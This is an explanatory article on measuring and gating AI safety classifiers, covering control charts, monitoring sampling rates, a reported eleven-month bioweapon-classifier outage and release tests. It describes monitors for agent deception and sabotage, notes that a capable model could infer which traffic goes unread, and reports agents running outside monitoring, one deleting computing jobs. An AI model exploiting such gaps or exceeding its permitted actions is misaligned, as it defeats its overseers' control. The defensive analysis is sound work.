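The rate falls from the first row to the last, but the counts are small. If every query had the same independent chance of success, two equally strong systems would produce a gap at least as favourable as the one between the first two rows about one time in four. For the first and last rows, the figure is about one in seven. But the queries are not independent, because one attacker may send thousands while refining a single idea. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

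A control chart of this rate would detect changes very slowly. Starting from 0.009 per thousand, a CUSUM with a limit of 5 would need about 1.2 million queries to detect a doubling, and all four rounds together had 1.7 million. The rate also depends on who attacks. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A classifier would therefore look worse in months when the institute tests it.

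### Anthropic's monitoring plan

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models, required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were operating within an accepted range of risk. In quality control, that would be a specification limit. In response, the public version of the 2025 safeguards report lists things to monitor, including whether the classifiers work equally well on all product surfaces (the apps and interfaces through which people reach a model), whether jailbreaks are circulating in public, and whether the classifiers still cover the right subjects. The list has no sample sizes, error rates or alarm limits, although an internal version contains more detail.

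Anthropic gives one number that could serve as a limit. It expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one in every five to ten days. A period when the classifiers are down and the model answers harmful queries counts as somewhat worse than such a day, and Anthropic expected these periods to be rare.

The plan also includes a way to estimate recall. Anthropic intends to run its monitoring classifiers, which look for jailbreaks after the fact, on the systems used in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report jailbreaks. Everyone there is a known attacker, so the share of successful attackers that the classifiers identify is an estimate of their recall. These attackers are more skilled than most users, but an ongoing programme would supply new test cases as techniques change.

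Anthropic has 30 days to investigate and take corrective action after it learns of a change that could materially weaken its safety case. Such a deadline matters as much as the choice of chart. If the slow decline in the running example continued for 30 days after the CUSUM's alarm while staff looked for the cause, it would cause about 900 extra misses, on top of about 970 before the alarm.

### Sampling rates for internal traffic

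Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes monitors with a different purpose, detecting deception, sabotage and similar behaviour by the AI agents that Anthropic's staff use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, lists the monitors' sampling rates.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from common agent software | All |
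| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

An audit sample needs this kind of sampling rule. Each problem found in the 0.2% sample represents about 500, so Anthropic could in principle estimate how many problems there are in each kind of traffic. The lower rates are of little use for catching rare events. An incident confined to one exchange has a one in 500 chance of falling into the 0.2% sample, so it would take about 350 such incidents to have an even chance of sampling at least one. If an agent misbehaves over 100 exchanges and the software samples each exchange independently, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 18%.

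Some exchanges, however, cannot be selected, because the monitors do not cover all employees and skip some uses other than coding. thezvi objects that a capable model could work out which traffic nobody reads, and proposes giving every output a small random chance of being monitored, however harmless it seems. This would also make the sample suitable for estimating an overall rate.

A second stage filters the monitors' flags and passes about 50 records of agents' actions a week to human researchers. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. The number of records people read is therefore a poor statistic to chart. If staff always read the 50 most worrying records, that number stays at 50 even when the agents or the filter get worse. Inserting known bad records at the start of the pipeline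 would show how many of them reach a human reader.

### Eleven months without a classifier

The August report also discloses the longest known outage of a safety classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the fullest account. Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block content about biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, roughly 400,000 a day. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even a less capable attacker.

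The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of the classifiers' results, so nothing reached the people who normally review flagged exchanges.

In its May 2025 plan, Anthropic had promised to keep an inventory of deployed models across surfaces and to test regularly for consistency between them. The contractor platforms may not have counted as product surfaces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, published while the classifiers were still off, did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

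### Which charts would have noticed

Most of the charts an operator would use to monitor recall would have shown nothing unusual. The table applies them to the hypothetical service, assuming that 400,000 of its 10 million daily exchanges come from a contractor platform where the classifier has never run.

| Chart | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Recall on test items sent through the main product | 95%, as at launch |
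| Recall from an audit sample of logged verdicts | 95%, because the sample contains nothing from the contractor platform |
| Flag rate of the whole service | No change since launch |
| Flags on the contractor platform, compared with its own baseline | Zero in the baseline and zero ever since |
| Verdicts as a share of exchanges on each platform | 0% on the contractor platform from the first day |
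| Harmful test items sent through each platform | Every item missed on the contractor platform |

The fault in the fourth row was there from the start, so the baseline would have made zero flags look normal. The share of exchanges with a verdict avoids this problem because it doesn't need a baseline. Every exchange should have a verdict, so a platform where none do has a fault.

The count of exchanges has to come from a system that the same flag can't switch off, such as the one that bills customers or routes requests. If the dashboard took its list of platforms from the classifier's own logs, the contractor platform would have had no row, which is easier to overlook than a row showing zero.

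Separate figures for each platform are essential. Even if the classifier had worked on the contractor platform at first and failed later, the service's total number of verdicts would have fallen by only 4%, less than the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Comparing flag rates between platforms would also have helped. Anthropic later had a model review the contractors' messages, and the model rated 1,197 conversations as high risk, or between three and four a day. If such conversations had occurred at random at a steady rate, only about one three-day period in 40,000 would have had none. Many came from red-teaming exercises, which happen in bursts, so a few weeks without a flag would have been plausible, but eleven months would not.

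Seeded test items would have found the fault almost at once. The CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the miss rate raises an alarm after eight misses in a row, so sending eight harmful items a day through each platform would be enough to detect a complete outage. But the test account would need the same settings as the contractors' accounts, because an ordinary account would not carry the internal-use flag and the classifier would catch its items as usual.

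Even a total outage can be hard to notice. This one affected a small part of the traffic and began when the classifiers launched, so there was no drop to see.

### What the later review could establish

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent on the contractor platforms during those months. Of the 1,197 conversations it rated high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming by others. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects serious help with a weapon to take repeated exchanges over weeks.

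The staff's reading measured Sonnet 5's precision but not how many harmful conversations it missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would hardly have helped, because even if staff had read 2,000 and found none harmful, about 200,000 of the unflagged exchanges could still have been harmful.

The red-teaming conversations could provide a better check, because many participants were trying to obtain dangerous information. The share of those attempts that Sonnet 5 flagged would be an estimate of its recall, at least for deliberate attacks.

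The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the conversations. According to rud.is, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect misuse spread over many requests. This would make audit samples possible for the first time for customers whose data Anthropic does not currently keep. But if the contractors' conversations had been kept for only 30 days, a review in April 2026 could have covered only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges.

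The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it is now more likely to have other, similar problems it doesn't know about. The August report gives some support for this. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw in a data-labelling platform to get a key to its models. They had access to one of its most capable models for about two weeks, also without biological classifiers. In another incident, staff did not learn that a group of agents had been running outside all monitoring until an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs.

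thezvi recounts a third case, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Nobody noticed until staff investigated the odd behaviour of a recent model. Here too, a few known transcripts planted in the data before each training run would have shown that the filters were letting them through.

The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's record may look worse than theirs because the company discloses more. How often such outages occur across the industry is unknown.

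### Counts in transparency reports

Companies also publish how many violations they detect. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material and related offences that the company sent to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown images.

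The classifier's figure is a count of its catches, so a fall in recall from 95% to 90% would look the same as a fall of about 5% in the number of such uploads.

Hash matching could help separate the two. It identifies known abuse images in live traffic without relying on the classifier, so an operator can run the classifier on them and count how many it flags, and nobody has to label anything. At almost 500 reports a week, the standard error of a weekly recall estimate near 95% would be about one percentage point. The estimate would probably be too high for new images, since the classifier may have seen the known ones in training, but it could still reveal a fault in the classifier or its threshold.

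The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers parts of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. Its overview describes the classifiers, while the figures are in standard templates. Anthropic notes in the overview that the templates' format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

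An error rate of this kind can be far below the true rate if it counts only successful appeals. Suppose 4% of the users behind the hypothetical service's 4,050 daily false flags appeal and win. The service would then reverse 162 of 5,000 flags and report an error rate of 3.2%, although 81% of its flags are wrong. After five months of slow decline, it would reverse 162 of 4,950 flags and report a rate of 3.3%. The reported rate also excludes missed exchanges, because users do not appeal when a harmful request gets through.

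Deliberate changes to a classifier make all these series harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company redrew the boundary between allowed and blocked biology content and retrained the classifier, which now triggers on many fewer harmless requests. The classifier's flag count should have dropped, so a published series should mark the date of each new version and start a new baseline from that date.

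### Social platforms and hospitals

Social platforms have published more measurements from random samples than AI developers have. Facebook and Pinterest estimate the prevalence of harmful content that users saw, including content that moderation missed. For the hypothetical service, the equivalent would be the share of traffic that is harmful and unflagged, which is five exchanges per million at launch. This share measures how much harm reaches people rather than how well the classifier works.

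Of the practices that companies have described, Pinterest's daily sampling comes closest to a control chart, although it tracks prevalence instead of recall.

In medicine, researchers have published charts based on real outcomes. For example, Steiner and colleagues charted outcomes for heart surgeons, and Feng and colleagues did so for a prediction model. The study by Zamzmi and colleagues, led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, charted only the input images.

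Hospitals follow up every patient after surgery, so they record a death within 30 days whether or not anyone had predicted it. AI developers can't copy this advantage, because a harmful exchange that a classifier misses usually leaves no such record, and the operator has to pay someone to look for it.

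## Turning chart results into release gates

When a chart raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether the current version of the classifier stays in service and whether the next one may replace it. A release gate is a rule for these decisions that the operator sets before seeing the results. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, and that they found it unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly.

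### Control limits and specification limits

Control limits describe only a classifier's normal variation. A specification limit is the worst performance the operator will accept, and the operator sets it by deciding how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the operator in the running example requires recall of at least 92%, so that the classifier misses no more than 80 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges a day.

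A classifier can cross the chart's control limit without crossing the release limit, or the reverse. If an improved version drops from 97% recall to 95%, a chart with a 3% baseline miss rate will eventually give an alarm, although recall is still well above the 92% release limit. If a classifier's recall stays steadily below 92%, a chart that uses its usual miss rate as the baseline will give only false alarms, because the miss rate hasn't changed.

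The 92% line works badly as an alarm limit on the weekly chart. With 100 test items a week, a classifier that still has 95% recall would fall below the line, by missing more than eight items, in about one week in 16. One whose recall had dropped to 90% would stay at or above the line in about a third of weeks. A release gate therefore needs more test items than one weekly point provides.

### The parts of a gate

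A gate for the running example could have four conditions:

1. Recall is at least 92%, with 95% confidence.
2. Recall is less than two points below that of the current version, with 95% confidence.
3. The new version raises at most 4,500 false flags a day.
4. None of the charts has an unexplained alarm.

To check a minimum recall of 92%, the team could run 450 harmful test items through the new version and approve it if it misses at most 26. A version with exactly 92% recall would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with 95% recall about 81% of the time. A version with 93% recall meets the minimum but would pass only about 18% of the time, because the test requires strong evidence that recall is above 92%. A stricter minimum needs a larger test, with about 910 items for 93% and 3,300 for 94%, to give a version with 95% recall an 80% chance of passing.

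The ceiling on false positives stops a team from passing the recall tests by lowering the threshold. Retraining can also raise false positives. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the training cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A set of 10,000 harmless test items would produce only about four false flags, too few to test the ceiling. The team can instead run the new version in shadow deployment on live traffic. If the version raises 5,000 flags a day and reviewers find that 324 of 400 randomly sampled flags are false, the estimate is 4,050 false flags a day, with a 95% upper bound of about 4,210.

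An unexplained alarm should delay a release because the test items may no longer resemble current traffic or the labels may have become unreliable. If a chart gives a false alarm every 85 weeks and each investigation takes two weeks, false alarms block releases only about 2% of the time.

A version has to pass every part of the gate, so one whose true recall falls short of either requirement still has at most about a 5% chance of approval. But good versions are also rejected more often, because they could fail any of the parts by chance.

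### Showing that a new version is not much worse

An ordinary significance test on a small sample rarely finds differences, so a team that approves a new version because the test found no difference from the current one might release a worse classifier. With 100 separate items for each version, the test would miss a fall in recall from 95% to 90% about 62% of the time.

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and approves it only if the data contradict this. If both versions have a miss rate p, the margin is Δ and each version scores different items, the number of items per version is

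n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

The constants give a 5% chance of approving a version that is worse by exactly the margin, and an 80% chance of approving one that is equally good. For a 5% miss rate and a two-percentage-point margin, n is about 1,470. At 100 fresh items a week, collecting enough for just one version would take 15 weeks.

If both versions score the same items, only the items on which they disagree affect the result. With d as the share of such items,

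n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / Δ²

When the versions disagree on 4% of items, the test needs about 620 items, and the versions will disagree on roughly 25 of them. The new version passes if it misses at most about four more items than the current one. If the versions' errors were independent, they would disagree on 9.5% of items, and the test would again need 1,470 items. Testing both versions on the same items therefore reduces the sample size most when the new version is a small modification of the current one. Halving the margin to one point quadruples both sample sizes.

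With 620 items, a version with 95% recall has about a 92% chance of meeting the 92% minimum and an 80% chance of passing the comparison. Its chance of passing both is at least 72%. The team would need about 1,080 items to raise the chance of passing the comparison to 95%.

### Stopping a test early

When a version is very good or very bad, the result is often clear long before the last item. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as the CUSUM, but its sum can go below zero, and the test ends when the sum reaches either an upper or a lower limit.

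To distinguish a 5% miss rate from an 8% one, each miss adds ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470 and each catch subtracts 0.032. For error rates close to those of the fixed test, the limits are

approve: ln[0.05/(1 − 0.20)] = −2.77

reject: ln[(1 − 0.05)/0.20] = 1.56

The team approves a version that catches the first 87 items, and each miss adds about 15 to the number of catches required. The team rejects a version that misses the first four items. On average, the test takes about 270 items when the true miss rate is 5% and 170 when it is 8%, compared with 450 for the fixed test. Individual tests can run much longer, so the team should set a maximum and reject any version that reaches it without a result.

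Using fewer items helps most when each one needs new human work, as in a red-team exercise. Running seeded items that already have labels takes almost no extra work, so the team may as well use them all and get a more precise estimate.

### Gradual loss over successive releases

A non-inferiority margin allows small losses, which can add up to a large one over several releases. In the next table, each of five releases loses 1.5 points of recall, which is within the two-point margin.

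| Version | Recall | Missed per day | Loss against previous version | Loss against launch version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 95.0% | 50 | | |
| Release 1 | 93.5% | 65 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Release 2 | 92.0% | 80 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Release 3 | 90.5% | 95 | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Release 4 | 89.0% | 110 | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Release 5 | 87.5% | 125 | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |

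All five would correctly pass a test with enough items, and the service would end up missing two and a half times as many harmful exchanges as at launch. With only 620 items, a version that loses 1.5 points passes about 15% of the time, so this sequence is unlikely. But a version that loses half a point passes almost 60% of the time, and 15 such releases would also bring recall down to 87.5%. If the team tested one such version every two weeks, 15 would pass in about a year.

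Drug-trial researchers call this effect bio-creep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the standard one can pass a non-inferiority trial and become the standard for the next trial. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the same effect in diagnostic software by simulating a manufacturer that proposes a new version at every time step. To gain approval, a version had to be better on at least one of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged), and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

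In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version under four policies.

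| Compared with | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Last approved version only | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Original version only | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All previously approved versions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| No updates allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 |

In the first simulation, comparing each proposed version only with the last approved one allowed about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Comparing only with the original version prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it approved versions that had lost much of the earlier improvement. Comparing each proposal with every previously approved version did well in both simulations.

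That policy also limits the total chance of error. A gate with a 5% error rate that tests 12 unacceptable versions in a year has a 46% chance of approving at least one of them. Feng and colleagues allow an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is outside the window. If the operator in the running example limited the chance of any bad approval to 5% a year over 12 tests, each test would need about 1,210 paired items instead of 620.

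Stricter control can also delay improvements. When the simulated manufacturer retrained on growing data, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.83 with the strict policy and 0.92 when every update went live without a test.

Comparing a safety classifier with more versions needs no extra labels, because the launch version, the best earlier version and the current one can all score the same items. The team has to keep the old versions working and run them on current items, because comparing a new result with the recall measured at launch would confuse a change in the classifier with a change in traffic.

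The launch version may also do worse on current traffic. In the slow decline, its recall falls to 90% after five months, so a new version with 89% recall would pass a comparison that allows a two-point gap. The 92% minimum would still block that version, so the gate needs both an absolute limit and a comparison.

Changing traffic also weakens the statistical guarantees. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees require data from an unchanging population. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose relative quality changed over time, the strict policy approved some that looked better only temporarily. The last approved version had an average sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the original at the same point. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic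 policy handling the updates in between.

### Setting alarm limits from costs

The choice of an alarm limit is also a choice between false alarms and extra misses during the delay. An operator can compare the two by estimating

yearly cost = false alarms per year × cost of one + declines per year × extra misses before the alarm × cost of one miss

The table assumes that the miss rate suddenly doubles once every two years on average. It uses the CUSUM designed for such a change, with 100 test items a week. All losses are measured in missed exchanges, so a false alarm counted as 50 misses is one that the operator would accept to prevent 50 misses.

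| Alarm limit | False alarms per year | Extra misses before the alarm | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs 50 misses | Yearly cost if it costs 400 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.8 | 190 | 1,090 | 8,010 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 350 | 440 | 2,330 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 510 | 340 | 960 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 680 | 370 | 580 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 850 | 430 | 510 |

The best limit is 4 if a false alarm is as bad as 50 misses, and 6 if it is as bad as 400. An eightfold change in this ratio moves the best limit by only two, so a rough estimate of the ratio is good enough. A team that uses a limit of 5 without this calculation is acting as if a false alarm were as bad as about 130 misses.

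As in the slow decline, a slow response increases the number of missed harmful exchanges. If the team takes 30 days to correct the fault after the alarm, the service misses another 1,500, more than it misses between the fault and the alarm at any limit in the table.

### From chart states to actions

The next table combines the state of the control chart with what the team knows about recall. "Above" and "below" mean that recall tested above or below the 92% minimum with 95% confidence.

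| Control chart | Recall | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Above | Keep | Release if it passes the gate |
| No alarm | Uncertain | Keep, and test more items | Hold until the result is clear |
| No alarm | Below | Retrain, and restrict the guarded model | Release if it passes the gate |
| Alarm, cause unknown | Above or uncertain | Investigate | Hold |
| Alarm soon after a release | Uncertain or below | Roll back if the previous version does better on the same items | Hold |
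| Alarm without a recent release | Below | Investigate, retrain, and restrict the guarded model | Release a repair once it passes the gate |
| Alarm caused by a faulty judge or test set | Above, after correction | Keep, and correct the measurement | Repeat the affected tests |

Before a rollback, the team can quickly compare the current and previous versions on recent harmful items. Suppose that, out of 200 items, the previous version catches 12 that the current one misses, and the current one catches two that the previous one misses. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the current one would happen about one time in 150. If both versions miss the same new items, rolling back will not help.

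A developer can restrict the guarded model by limiting a risky feature to vetted customers or by withdrawing the model. Lowering the classifier's threshold is a milder measure, but it produces more false flags and catches few of the harmful exchanges that score near zero. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from the classifier that the company grants to vetted customers and can cancel if it finds misuse.

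A strict gate can block an urgent repair. If the current version's recall has fallen to 85%, a replacement with 91% recall would prevent 60 misses a day but still fail the 92% minimum. The operator could release the replacement temporarily if it is clearly better than the current version and the guarded model stays restricted until another version passes the full gate.

Some repairs also take less time than the tests. Anthropic reports that training a classifier on a newly discovered attack takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, although deployment may take days. The operator can run the repaired version alongside the current one and flag an exchange if either version flags it. Recall then cannot fall below the current version's, so the operator only needs to check immediately whether the extra false flags are tolerable.

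The team should restart the control chart's baseline after an approved release, a policy change, a replacement of the test set, or the correction of a measurement fault. After a false alarm, it should reset the CUSUM to zero but keep the old baseline. It should also keep the baseline if it cannot find the cause of an alarm, because the classifier may have become worse.

Each new baseline includes any earlier loss, so the specification limit must stay the same when the baseline changes, and each release test should still include the launch version.

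### What existing rules require

Public rules for AI updates focus more on procedure than on numbers. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get planned changes to AI software in medical devices approved in advance. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models. Its chairs say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that developers can use it voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's safeguards report covers the company's own classifiers.

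| Rules | Who sets the acceptable level | Comparison before an update | If the result is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plans | The manufacturer proposes criteria and the FDA reviews them | With the original and the last modified version | The manufacturer does not make the change |
| EU code | The developer, in advance | A new risk assessment if the change undermines the old one | The developer restricts, withdraws or recalls the model, as necessary |
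| Anthropic's 2025 report | Anthropic, mostly in qualitative terms | With an earlier classifier on the same attacks | Anthropic investigates and takes corrective action within 30 days |

The FDA plans are the closest to the gate described here. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each planned change, along with test data that developers cannot see during training. Comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified version protects against gradual loss of performance and the loss of earlier gains. The guidance sets no general figure for recall or a non-inferiority margin, but an approved plan should contain figures for its specific device.

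The FDA also allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a server crashes during the test, but repeating tests for weaker reasons would raise the chance of approving a bad version. A manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may face legal action.

The EU code requires measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and a safety margin in case people get around the model's safeguards. Its measures on accepting risk and releasing models don't set a minimum recall for classifiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but must do so before the release decision, so they can't relax the limit to fit the result.

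A developer could add a numerical limit within the code's existing procedure. Before releasing a model, the developer has to tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its safety argument would no longer hold. One of those conditions could be "recall below 92% on current test items". If recall fell below that limit, the developer would have to update its report and, if the risk was no longer acceptable, restrict the model or strengthen its safeguards.

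Anthropic considers it difficult to set a precise target for the robustness of its safeguards, because nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe from real-world statistics, so it requires significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. This difficulty is a good reason not to derive a minimum recall from an estimated number of deaths, but a developer can still limit how much recall may fall between versions. Anthropic already compares versions in this way. On one set of attacks from outside testers, its new classifier blocked 98.3% and an earlier one blocked 93.1%. For a release gate, the developer would also specify in advance what result would stop the release.

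### Tuning to the gate's test set

Any fixed test gives developers a reason to improve the test result instead of the classifier. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues named this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a major challenge for monitoring. The simplest way to inflate the result, even by accident, is to train on the test items. If a version misses 31 of the gate's 620 items and the team adds them to the training data, the next version may catch all 620 while its recall on live traffic stays near 95%.

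Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any training on the test items. If a team submits 20 versions that are all worse than the current one by the full margin, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing the versions on the same items makes their results correlated, which lowers this figure. But a team that sees which items each version missed can tailor its next changes to those items.

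The best protection is to use new items for each release and collect them after the developers have finished the version. Feng and colleagues' policies do this by testing each proposal only on data that arrive later. With monthly releases and 620 items for each, the operator needs about 7,400 fresh harmful items a year, compared with about 5,200 for the weekly chart. If the operator cannot find that many, it can keep the items secret, report only whether a version passed, and limit the number of attempts. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have used methods from privacy research to limit what repeated submissions reveal about the test data. Feng and colleagues point out that these methods cannot evaluate a version that needs new kinds of input data, but most updates to a text classifier don't need any.

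The operator should also keep the gate's items separate from those on the control chart and compare the two after each release. If a new version catches 98% of the gate's items but only 94% of fresh items of the same kinds, the gate's items have probably influenced the version's development. With 620 items in each set, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand releases.

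Training on harmful exchanges similar to those in the test is legitimate and usually useful, because it can raise recall on live traffic too. Removing the gate would not remove the temptation to tune to the test, since developers would still choose between versions by their results on some test set, probably one they had already used many times.
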